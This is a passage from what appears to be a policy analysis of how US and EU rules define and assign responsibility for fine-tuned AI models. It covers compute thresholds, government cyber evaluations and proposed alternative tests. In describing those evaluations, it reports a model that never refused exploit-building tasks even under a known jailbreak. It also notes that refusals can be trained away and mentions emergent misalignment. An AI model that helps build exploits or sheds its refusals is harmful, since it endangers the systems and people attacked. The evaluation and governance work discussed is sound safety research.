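NTIA also suggested ten factors for better definitions, including parameters, compute, the quality and confidentiality of the training data, the range of tasks a model can perform, and its performance in tests. The list, which NTIA did not present as complete, omits ease of modification, even though that was part of the order's own definition. Considering training data would still help a definition account for reachable abilities, because the results of fine-tuning seem to depend heavily on what a model has already seen.

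NTIA observes in a note that cheaper training can justify either a wider or a narrower definition. If smaller models become more dangerous, a rule should cover more of them. But if a very large number of people can train such models, nobody can enforce the rule, so it might be better to cover fewer. The same dilemma applies to fine-tuning, which a very large number of people can already afford.

The report ends with a template for the risk that a model helps someone create a weapon. Officials would record how much training the person would still need, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed using materials from a supplier with no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting certain models or the materials themselves. The template mentions fine-tuning only as something to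 control on closed models, by limiting training on biological or chemical data. Evaluators would begin by red-teaming leading models, and the template doesn't require them to fine-tune an open model first.

### Federal policy after the order

After the reporting duties ended with the order, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open weights. It also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to examine leading models for national security risks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. For this work, NIST sought companies to host and run open-weight models.

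*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) followed on 2 June 2026. It creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary oversight of them, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or advance approval for publishing or releasing a model. The government therefore cannot rely on this order to stop a company from releasing weights, even if it expects others to train the model to do something dangerous. The government can still test models and publish the results.

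### What CAISI tests

Some of the testing has a commercial and political purpose as well as a safety one. When CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, NIST quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that it showed "American AI dominates". According to NIST, CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI's reports on two later Chinese models describe its methods in enough detail to show how it treats modification.

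Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, but it did not fine-tune them. It states that it did not test versions of any model with the built-in safeguards removed.

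CAISI did try to bring out what GLM-5.2 could already do. It gave the model tools and a large token budget for some tasks. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also switched off the external filters that normally block dangerous requests to the American closed models in the comparison, so that it could measure their greatest abilities. All the models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them. This approach is close to the elicited reading of the EU definition, except that it allowed no training.

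The safeguard results show why that limit matters. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used a known jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. It calls its safeguard results a "lower bound" because people who have the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

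That caveat covers abilities the model already has, but not new ones that fine-tuning could add, and the report gives no estimate of those. The report leaves more unmeasured in biology, because CAISI's test of sensitive questions measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the government had an unusual opportunity to test the model before anyone could download it. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their first results on 23 July, before the weights were available, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NTIA thought that restrictions could be most effective during this period, but the assessment was not part of any approval process.

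The two institutes compared K3 with the leading closed models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June. These are two of the three baselines in NTIA's method.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing exploits (score) | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 tasks | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
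| Attack on a simulated company network, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access to the network. They also noted that the simulation was easier than real life in several ways, such as having no active defenders.

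By these figures, releasing K3's weights would make open models somewhat more capable but leave them well behind the closed ones. However, the assessment reports no results for a fine-tuned version of either open model. The eight-point gap between them as released could shrink or grow once people trained both on cyber tasks, as in the imaginary hacking test above. The institutes ran a limited set of tests because of how K3 was hosted, and fine-tuning it before the weights were public would probably have required Moonshot's help.

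CAISI had no such obstacle with GLM-5.2, since the weights were on its servers. It could have fine-tuned the model with a fixed budget and reported what abilities that added, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it. Under the revoked order's definition, the result would have been relevant to the model's legal status, provided someone had first decided how large a budget still counts as "easily".

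## How do US laws and bills since 2024 treat fine-tuned models?

While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, California's legislators were working on Senate Bill 1047, a stricter law for the largest AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version defined "hazardous capability" (helping someone make a biological weapon, for example) to include capabilities "even if they would not manifest but for fine tuning".

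The legislature passed a different version in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The federal government then issued an export rule for model weights but abandoned it before anyone had to comply. California later enacted a milder law, SB 53, and New York adopted a similar one, the RAISE Act. All of these start from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but they treat fine-tuned models differently.

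### SB 1047 left small modifications with the original developer

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and would have cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The definition did not mention generality or adaptability, so a chess program that met both thresholds would have counted.

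A model also qualified if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. The fine-tuner then became the new model's developer, with all of a developer's duties. From 2027 a state agency could have changed both compute figures, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

A modified copy below the fine-tuning threshold was meant to be a "covered model derivative", and the original developer stayed responsible for it. Before training began, that developer had to write a safety protocol that included tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with modifications after training, including fine-tuning, adding tools and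 removing safeguards. The developer could not release the model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm.

The bill therefore counted reachable abilities, but only dangerous ones and only for models already above the compute threshold. The duties of those models' developers depended on what other people could do with the models.

The cutoff of 3×10^25 FLOP is 30% of 10^26, so for a model just above the 10^26 threshold it is close to the EU's one-third criterion. But because the cutoff was fixed, someone fine-tuning a model originally trained with 10^27 FLOP would have become the developer after adding only 3% more compute, while the Commission's criterion would still require a third. Responsibility for larger open-weight models would therefore have passed from the original developer to a fine-tuner after proportionally less additional training.

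### A drafting problem with cheap fine-tuning

The bill's definition of a derivative appears to contain a mistake. It covers a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than that.

The Weibo team's run cost $7,800 for roughly 7×10^21 FLOP. At that price, $10 million buys about 9×10^24 FLOP, so only fine-tuning runs between that amount and 3×10^25 FLOP would have produced derivatives. A cheaper run would have produced a model that was neither a covered model nor a derivative, and nobody would have been accountable for it. Nearly all the experiments on reachable abilities fall into this category.

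The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this. Foley & Lardner (2024), describing the July version of the bill, mention only a compute threshold for fine-tuned derivatives. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also gives the fine-tuning threshold in FLOP, with no dollar figure. The $10 million condition makes sense as a way to keep small companies from becoming developers by accident, but someone seems to have added it to both definitions when it belonged in only one.

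A court might have saved the provision by reading the price as a description of the limit (3×10^25 FLOP, an amount that costs over $10 million) and not as a second condition on the fine-tuning run. The veto meant that no court had to decide this, but any similar rule that divides responsibility at a threshold would need definitions that leave no gap between the two sides.

### The dispute over open weights

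Companies that publish weights, including Meta, objected that the bill would hold them responsible for modifications they could neither foresee nor prevent. Their concern had some basis in the text, which required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause critical harm and, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. Neither is easy once the weights are public, so a company might have decided that the only safe option was not to publish them.

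Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The final text supports him on both points. The requirements to be able to shut a model down, secure it and report incidents within 72 hours applied to derivatives only if they were "controlled by" the developer. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

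SB 1047's penalties were also narrower than some critics suggested. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the attorney general could obtain fines if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled critical harm. Otherwise the remedy was a court order, though the final text also allowed fines for an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model. For a covered model, that maximum could easily exceed $10 million.

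These replies answer the objection about control better than the one about foresight. Reasonable care before release could include worst-case tests like the ones OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss. A court would have had to decide how much a developer should also have allowed for future methods, probably after something had gone badly wrong.

Newsom argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The bill did exclude specialist models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous they were. It also excluded any version fine-tuned from them, because it defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or a derivative of one. The law he signed a year later has the same limit.

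### SB 53 mentions adaptability

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates and rely on transparency and reporting. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a foundation model must meet three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set;
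- it is "designed for generality of output";
- it is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

This is almost exactly the definition that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 and the final AI Act dropped. Taken alone, "adaptable" clearly covers abilities that a model would gain only through further training. The word has little practical effect, though, because almost all of the law's duties concern frontier models. A model trained on broad data with 10^26 FLOP will nearly always be adaptable, so the condition excludes very few models above that threshold, and it cannot extend those duties to models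 below it.

Adaptability is also only one of three conditions that a model must meet. A very large weather model might be adaptable to air quality, ocean currents and crop yields, but the law would not cover it, even at 10^27 FLOP, because nobody designed it for generality of output. The definition can therefore exclude a specialist model because of its design, regardless of what the model could be adapted to do.

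The wording on adaptability would have mattered more in an earlier draft of SB 53, which also covered foundation models below the compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exclusion of those models among the bill's amendments. The law's whistleblower protection still extends to them. Employees of a frontier developer who assess or manage safety risks may report a substantial danger from any of its foundation models. Whether a small model is adaptable could therefore decide whether such an employee is protected, although the law applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

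### Who is the developer of a fine-tuned frontier model?

SB 53 has no separate category for derivative models, so responsibility for a modified model depends on who counts as a "frontier developer". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP as cumulative, covering both initial training and later fine-tuning. This is simple to apply when a company keeps training its own model. If the company uses 9×10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

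It is less clear what happens when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it for a few hundred dollars. The total compute is still above 10^26 FLOP, so the result is a frontier model as long as it remains a foundation model. If the original training compute counts toward the start-up's total, the start-up becomes a frontier developer, even though its modification is much smaller than either SB 1047 or the European Commission would require.

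The definition of a frontier developer suggests the opposite. It requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the start-up has used almost none. The legislature's findings support this narrower reading, since they mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. On this reading, an outsider becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 FLOP itself. That is higher than the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's training compute whenever the original model took less than 3×10^26 FLOP to train.

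The wider reading would not burden a small company much. Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less mainly have to publish basic facts about a model (such as its release date, languages and intended uses), report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only "large frontier developers", those with revenue above that amount, must publish and follow a safety framework.

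Under the narrower reading, the modified model has no developer with duties of its own, but SB 53 gives some support for the view that the original developer must consider the modified model in advance. Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for modification, and catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that deploying a frontier model will contribute to a disaster. A large developer that publishes weights should therefore treat the removal of safeguards as part of the risk.

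However, the law does not require any particular test. A large developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then do what it has described. If its framework covers only the model as released, SB 53 does not require it to fine-tune the model before assessing it, whereas the EU's Code of Practice would. The developer also decides when it has modified its own model enough to need a new transparency report, and its framework must explain how it makes that decision.

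By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, where a test of reachable abilities would do badly. But an outsider with the weights could verify the test's results more easily than a developer's figure for training compute. According to the findings, foundation models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and the state may then need another law.

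### New York tried to include distillation

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The distillation clause applied to smaller models with similar capabilities. Neither SB 53 nor the EU guidelines contain such a clause.

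This was a direct attempt to cover abilities that a small model acquires cheaply from a strong teacher. If s1's teacher had been a frontier model, 26 minutes of fine-tuning might have produced another frontier model, provided a court considered the two models' capabilities similar.

But the duties applied only to large developers, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as companies that had spent over $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and over $100 million in total. The s1 team would therefore have been exempt. The clause would also have missed DeepSeek's distilled models, because their teacher, R1, was trained with too little compute. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3×10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. In practice, the clause would mainly have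 applied to leading companies that make smaller, cheaper versions of their own best models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The amendment removed the distillation clause and the dollar threshold, and replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model and frontier developer in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* now match those in SB 53 almost word for word, and leave the same uncertainty about inherited compute.

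A distilled model therefore counts only if its own training, together with that of any model it started from, exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The calculation excludes the teacher's training, as do the Commission's guidelines. This leaves out the known method that takes the least compute to add ability to a small model. The original clause was hard to apply because many developers train on text from other companies' models, and some of that text is on the web. But New York could have kept the clause for companies that deliberately distil their own frontier models, since those companies know exactly what they used.

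The amended act adds one provision about responsibility, which lets a large frontier developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or safety incident. The developer would presumably rely on this if someone had fine-tuned its open-weight model before the harm occurred. The provision does not settle who is responsible or give the fine-tuner any duties.

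### The export rule's quarter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, took up fine-tuning for a different reason. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts make weapons. But the control began at 10^26 FLOP for every kind of model, without the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 had set for reporting biology models. The rule would therefore have applied to almost no specialised models like the one in its example.

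The rule did not apply to open-weight models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that it also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published model. If a company had published a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, the rule would no longer have restricted exports of closed models trained with less. This exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, but it compares models by compute alone, so it assumes that models trained with equal compute are equally capable, both before and after fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the wider exemption for open-weight models because it leaves most open-source development outside the controls.

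BIS also set a threshold for companies that train a published model further and keep the result private. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the new model was controlled if the extra training exceeded 2.5×10^25 FLOP or 25% of the total training operations, whichever was higher.

A quarter sounds stricter than the EU's third, but the two may be the same. Let O be the compute used for the original model and A the compute added. If "total" includes the added training, the limit is reached when

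A / (O + A) = 1/4, which gives A = O/3.

If "total" includes the fine-tuning compute, a quarter of the total equals a third of the original training compute. If it means only the original training compute, the limit for a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP is a quarter of that, or 5×10^25 FLOP, compared with 6.7×10^25 under the one-third criterion. Either way, BIS, like the Commission, set the share too high for ordinary fine-tuning to reach.

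BIS used the 25% figure again for approved data centres abroad, and the wording there is clear. They could fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the original model's training operations. BIS was stricter about controlled models that someone had fine-tuned in another country. If the foreign-made weights were already controlled, further training or compression did not exempt them, however small the change. This is sensible for export controls because a copy with a few altered weights is as useful to a rival as the original. Someone deciding who should write the safety documentation, however, may care more about who made the change.

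None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration seems to have kept the exemption for published weights in its own policy. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the voluntary review framework the White House finalised in 2026 does not cover open-weight models, although the government does not plan to publish it.

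### One specialist under each rule

The table compares the four US rules.

| Rule | Is adaptability in the definition? | Does later fine-tuning count? | Who answers for a modified model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | No | Yes; it creates a new covered model at 3×10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | The fine-tuner above that line; below it, the original developer, if the cost condition was a mistake | Vetoed, September 2024 |
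| SB 53 (California) | Yes, with broad data and general design | Yes, towards 10^26 FLOP | A frontier developer for its own versions; an outsider probably only after using 10^26 FLOP itself | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Yes, as in SB 53 | Yes, as in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible | Takes effect January 2027 |
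| Export rule (federal) | No | Yes, for private versions of open-weight models, above 2.5×10^25 FLOP or 25% | Whoever exports the weights | Abandoned, May 2025 |

Suppose a large company trains a general model with a trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, using about 2×10^26 FLOP, and publishes the weights. A small firm then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of chemistry data to predict how compounds react. This uses 6×10^20 FLOP and, at the price of the Weibo run, costs about $700. The new model turns out to be much better than the original at designing toxic compounds.

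Under the apparent intent of SB 1047, the small firm would have had no duties as a developer. The large company would have had to test, before publishing the weights, whether derivatives like this one posed an unreasonable risk. Under the bill's literal wording, the chemistry model cost too little to count as a derivative. The company would still have had to consider modifications when it tested the original model, but the rules on derivatives would not have applied to the chemistry model.

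Under SB 53, the original model is a frontier model and the large company is a frontier developer. The small firm has used less than 1/100,000 of the compute threshold, so on the narrower reading it is not a frontier developer. The chemistry model may not even be a foundation model, because the firm designed it for a single purpose and not for generality of output. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by incidents that involve a frontier model, so the large company could argue that an accident with the chemistry model is not such an incident. That would be an odd result, since the model probably keeps most of the original's breadth, and the change that made it dangerous would also have taken it outside the definition. New York's law has the same results, and under it the company could also argue that the firm is responsible.

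The export rule would not have restricted the original model, because its weights were public. The firm could have kept its fine-tuned version private and exported it without a licence, because the extra training used far less than 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

In the EU, the firm would also be far below the one-third criterion. But the large company's model would be presumed to have systemic risk, and if the company followed the Code of Practice, it would have to fine-tune the model in its own tests and leave a margin for abilities others might add.

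If the firm had started from Qwen's smallest maths model instead, neither state law would have applied to anyone. Fine-tuning would have to raise that model's training compute to more than 500 times its original level before California or New York treated it as a frontier model, regardless of what abilities it gained.

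## What could replace a share of compute as the test?

Regulators in the EU and the United States have mostly used compute to decide when fine-tuning matters legally, although a run that uses little compute can add a lot of ability. Williams and colleagues suggest that a test for deciding which modifiers to regulate should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game, and not cover too many people. Compute is easy to measure but tracks risk poorly. A regulator could instead measure how much a model's behaviour has changed, test it for particular dangerous abilities, or measure how much further training it needs to learn new ones.

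### Measuring how much the model changed

Aviation regulators already judge modifications by their effects. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft has to test how they affect the whole aircraft. A change counts as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance or reliability.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI. It is one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. The experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, but the guidelines still use compute as the test.

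Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, but consider a change in behaviour relevant. They would measure the change in the same way whoever made it, whereas the Commission treats a provider's own updates differently from an outsider's. Their preferred method starts from the test of four cognitive domains that Burden and colleagues proposed for deciding whether a model is general. An evaluator gives the test to both models and compares the two sets of scores, or ability profiles. If Oᵢ is the original model's score in domain i and Mᵢ the modified model's, two possible distances are

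sum of differences = Σ |Mᵢ − Oᵢ|

largest difference = max |Mᵢ − Oᵢ|

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the sum because it reflects changes in every domain. It also adds up over successive modifications, provided no ability rises in one round and falls in another. A company therefore could not hide a large change by splitting it into small rounds, as it might under the one-third criterion.

Evaluators can also compare the two models' answers question by question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for this called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Raw agreement would be misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. CAPA corrects for this:

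CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement. For each multiple-choice question, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds up the products, and then averages over all questions. E is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate:

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. CAPA is 1 if the models always choose the same option with certainty, 0 if they agree as much as unrelated models would, and negative if they agree less.

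### One ability jumps and the others stay put

Suppose a model scores 3 in all four domains. It also takes a test of 100 four-option questions, 25 per domain, and gets 15 right in each domain. Three people then each modify the original model. The first raises only its reasoning score, to 5, and the model now gets 23 of the 25 reasoning questions right. The second raises all four scores slightly, to 3.6, and the model gets 17 questions right in each domain. The third leaves the scores unchanged, but the model gets different questions right.

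After the first modification, the two models differ only on the eight reasoning questions that the modified model newly gets right, so they give the same answer to the other 92. If the evaluator counts only the chosen answers and ignores probabilities, A is 0.92. E is 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.32 × 1/3, or about 0.45, which gives a CAPA of 0.85.

| Modification | Sum of differences | Largest difference | CAPA, all questions | CAPA, reasoning only |
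|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning jumps from 3 to 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| All four abilities rise to 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Same scores, different answers | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

(For the last row, the two models are both right on 40 questions and give the same wrong answer on eight.)

Which modified model counts as new depends on the measure. A threshold of 2.2 for the sum would include only the model that improved slightly at everything, while a threshold of 1 for the largest difference would include only the model with the jump in reasoning. A rule that required CAPA to fall below 0.5 on the whole test would cover only the third model, which is no more capable than before. The same rule applied to the reasoning questions alone would also cover the first.

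Pacchiardi and colleagues think the choice between profiles and comparisons of individual answers depends on whether a regulator values detecting broad change or change in a particular field. They prefer profiles, which suit the broader aim, because Article 3(63) concerns a wide range of tasks. An evaluator would need an impractically large collection of tests to get a comparable picture from individual answers. With profiles, the evaluator could also reuse results that a provider would already have if the law tested generality in the same way.

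That reasoning makes sense for deciding whether a model is general, but it works badly for a model that gains one dangerous skill. In the example, the sum gives a large jump in one ability less weight than small gains in four. A real case could be worse, because none of the four domains measures specialist knowledge. Someone could teach a model a lot about pathogens without improving its attention, comprehension, abstraction or reasoning, and the distance would be close to zero. Removing the model's refusals would also leave the distance close to zero, because refusal is a tendency rather than an ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such tendencies to the profile, but leave this for future work.

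### Problems with the measurements

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models that grade or train other models, and found that graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. CAPA therefore picks up similarities that matter outside the test, but it was not designed to identify modified models, and as a legal test it can miss even an exact copy. Suppose a model always gives the right option a probability of 70% and each of three wrong options 10%. If an evaluator compares it with an exact copy of itself, A and E are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0, as if the two were unrelated. Counting only the chosen answers avoids this problem, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that this version predicts models' behaviour in later use less well.

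A fixed CAPA threshold could also become outdated. Goel and colleagues found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they improve. Models trained separately by different companies might eventually look as similar as an original and its modified version do today.

Any measure of change also depends on the test settings. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before and after fine-tuning. With answers limited to 192 tokens, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.0 before fine-tuning and 14.0 after. With a limit of 768 tokens, it scored 24.0 before and 14.5 after. The shorter limit made a loss look like a gain because it cut the original model off before it finished reasoning. A modifier who could choose the settings could easily make a change look larger or smaller,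 so a law would have to specify them.

Anyone with access to both models could run these comparisons, which Pacchiardi and colleagues expect to be "moderately burdensome". A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has both. The original provider could save modifiers half the work by publishing its model's profile.

### Cheaper signs of a large change

Pacchiardi and colleagues look for quantities that could predict a change in behaviour, so that not every modified model has to be tested. They consider money, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as how many weights it changes. Williams and colleagues add the type of data. The table shows how early a modifier would know each quantity and the shortcomings of each.

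| Quantity | Known before the modification? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, approximately | Misses small runs with large effects |
| Money | Yes, approximately | The same, and prices change |
| Amount of data | Yes | Misses small datasets, such as those that remove safeguards |
| Type of data | Yes | Weapons-related biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Size of the change to the weights | No | Its effect on behaviour is uncertain |

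Nobody can tell from theory alone how well these quantities predict behaviour, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose an experiment for each common method of modification. Researchers would choose the quantities that describe the method, vary them systematically on several models, and measure how much each model's profile changes. To study quantisation, for example, they could store the weights of several models with 8, 6 and 4 bits per number and test each version. If a quantity predicted the change well, a regulator could convert a threshold for behaviour into a threshold for that quantity.

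This would probably work better for quantisation than for fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of training can have very different effects. A useful formula would also have to account for what a model had learned in pretraining. Differences in pretraining seem to explain why DeepSeek's former maths-specialist models gained so much more from a little training than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

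Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold for any of their measures. They consider setting one a policy choice, and they had no data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. Their framework can measure change, but it would need a threshold to serve as a legal test.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider whether a provider could account for modifications in advance, as the Act allows for high-risk systems that keep learning. The provider would need to show that there is a limit to how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon, because nobody can generally predict what a neural network will learn from data not yet seen. A provider that tests the modifications it thinks of therefore cannot guarantee that others won't have a larger effect.

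### Triggers for dangerous abilities

The legal test could be whether the modified model can do something particularly dangerous, regardless of the size of the change. Under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, certain capabilities already trigger stronger precautions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts this approach with regulators' use of compute as a proxy.

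*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the two capability levels in OpenAI's framework. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI used the High level when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous others could make it. A law could apply the same thresholds to anyone who releases a modified model, even if the fine-tuning took only minutes.

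Such a trigger would cover the small, dangerous modifications that the one-third criterion misses. It could also cover specialist models, such as biological design tools, without anyone having to decide whether they are general. Because it does not test for generality, it could not replace the definition in Article 3(63). A model that became competent at law, translation and programming would not trigger it, although companies that build on the model might need documentation.

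Lawmakers would also have to list the dangers in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the ability to pause AI development, objects that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find failures that nobody has thought of. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "significantly". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises OpenAI for approving its own models of how harm could occur without independent validation. A regulator would have to set the legal levels, because otherwise each company could choose one that its model does not reach.

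Large developers and government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI can run the tests, but most people who fine-tune models cannot, because the tests require experts in fields such as virology and cybersecurity and some of the test material is sensitive. A more practical rule might require a full test only when there is a warning sign. Williams and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials as one possible sign. This sign is easy to check in advance, but using it would also affect much ordinary biology.

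Hacker and Holweg propose a short review, which they call consequence scanning, that could serve as a first step before any testing. It also applies to changes that involve no training. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually be harmless, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files could make the company a provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues would count neither connection as a modification of the model, since the weights stay the same.

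A small firm could carry out such a review in an afternoon, but its quality depends on the firm's imagination and honesty. The review is also weakest when small modifications have the most surprising effects. For example, a modifier who does not expect emergent misalignment would not find it by thinking about the consequences, so someone has to test the modified model.

### Counting what a model can learn within a budget

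Measuring change and testing for danger both work best once a modified model exists. A regulator who wants to know at release what Qwen's smallest maths model could become needs a test of the original. One possibility is to count an ability if the model can reach it within a fixed budget. Let

cost(M, t) = the least that anyone must spend to make model M competent at task t

The model counts as having the ability if cost(M, t) ≤ B, where B is the budget. It counts as general-purpose if this is true of at least K tasks on an agreed list.

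"Competent" also needs a definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a usable one. It counts an ability as present if the model's average score over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and small changes in wording do not affect that score. It counts an ability as absent if the model needs training to acquire it. A definition with a budget would also include those absent abilities that the model could acquire through training within the budget.

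The three readings of Article 3(63) correspond to different sizes of budget. With a budget of zero and ordinary prompts, a regulator judges the model as released. A very small budget brings out abilities the model already has, which is close to the elicited reading. A larger budget gives the adaptable reading and adds the limit that the Act lacks.

The definition must also specify whether one copy of the model has to learn all K tasks within a single budget, or whether each task gets its own copy and budget. Whisper might pass with separate copies, although each tool researchers have made from it is narrow. The single-copy version is harder to pass, but it is closer to the Act, which requires one model to perform many tasks. *ReAD* (2026), which studies how to divide a fixed number of training tokens among several abilities, notes that training a model for one ability can unintentionally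 shift others. Learning ten tasks together may therefore take more or less training than learning them separately would take in total.

### Has anyone proposed this as law?

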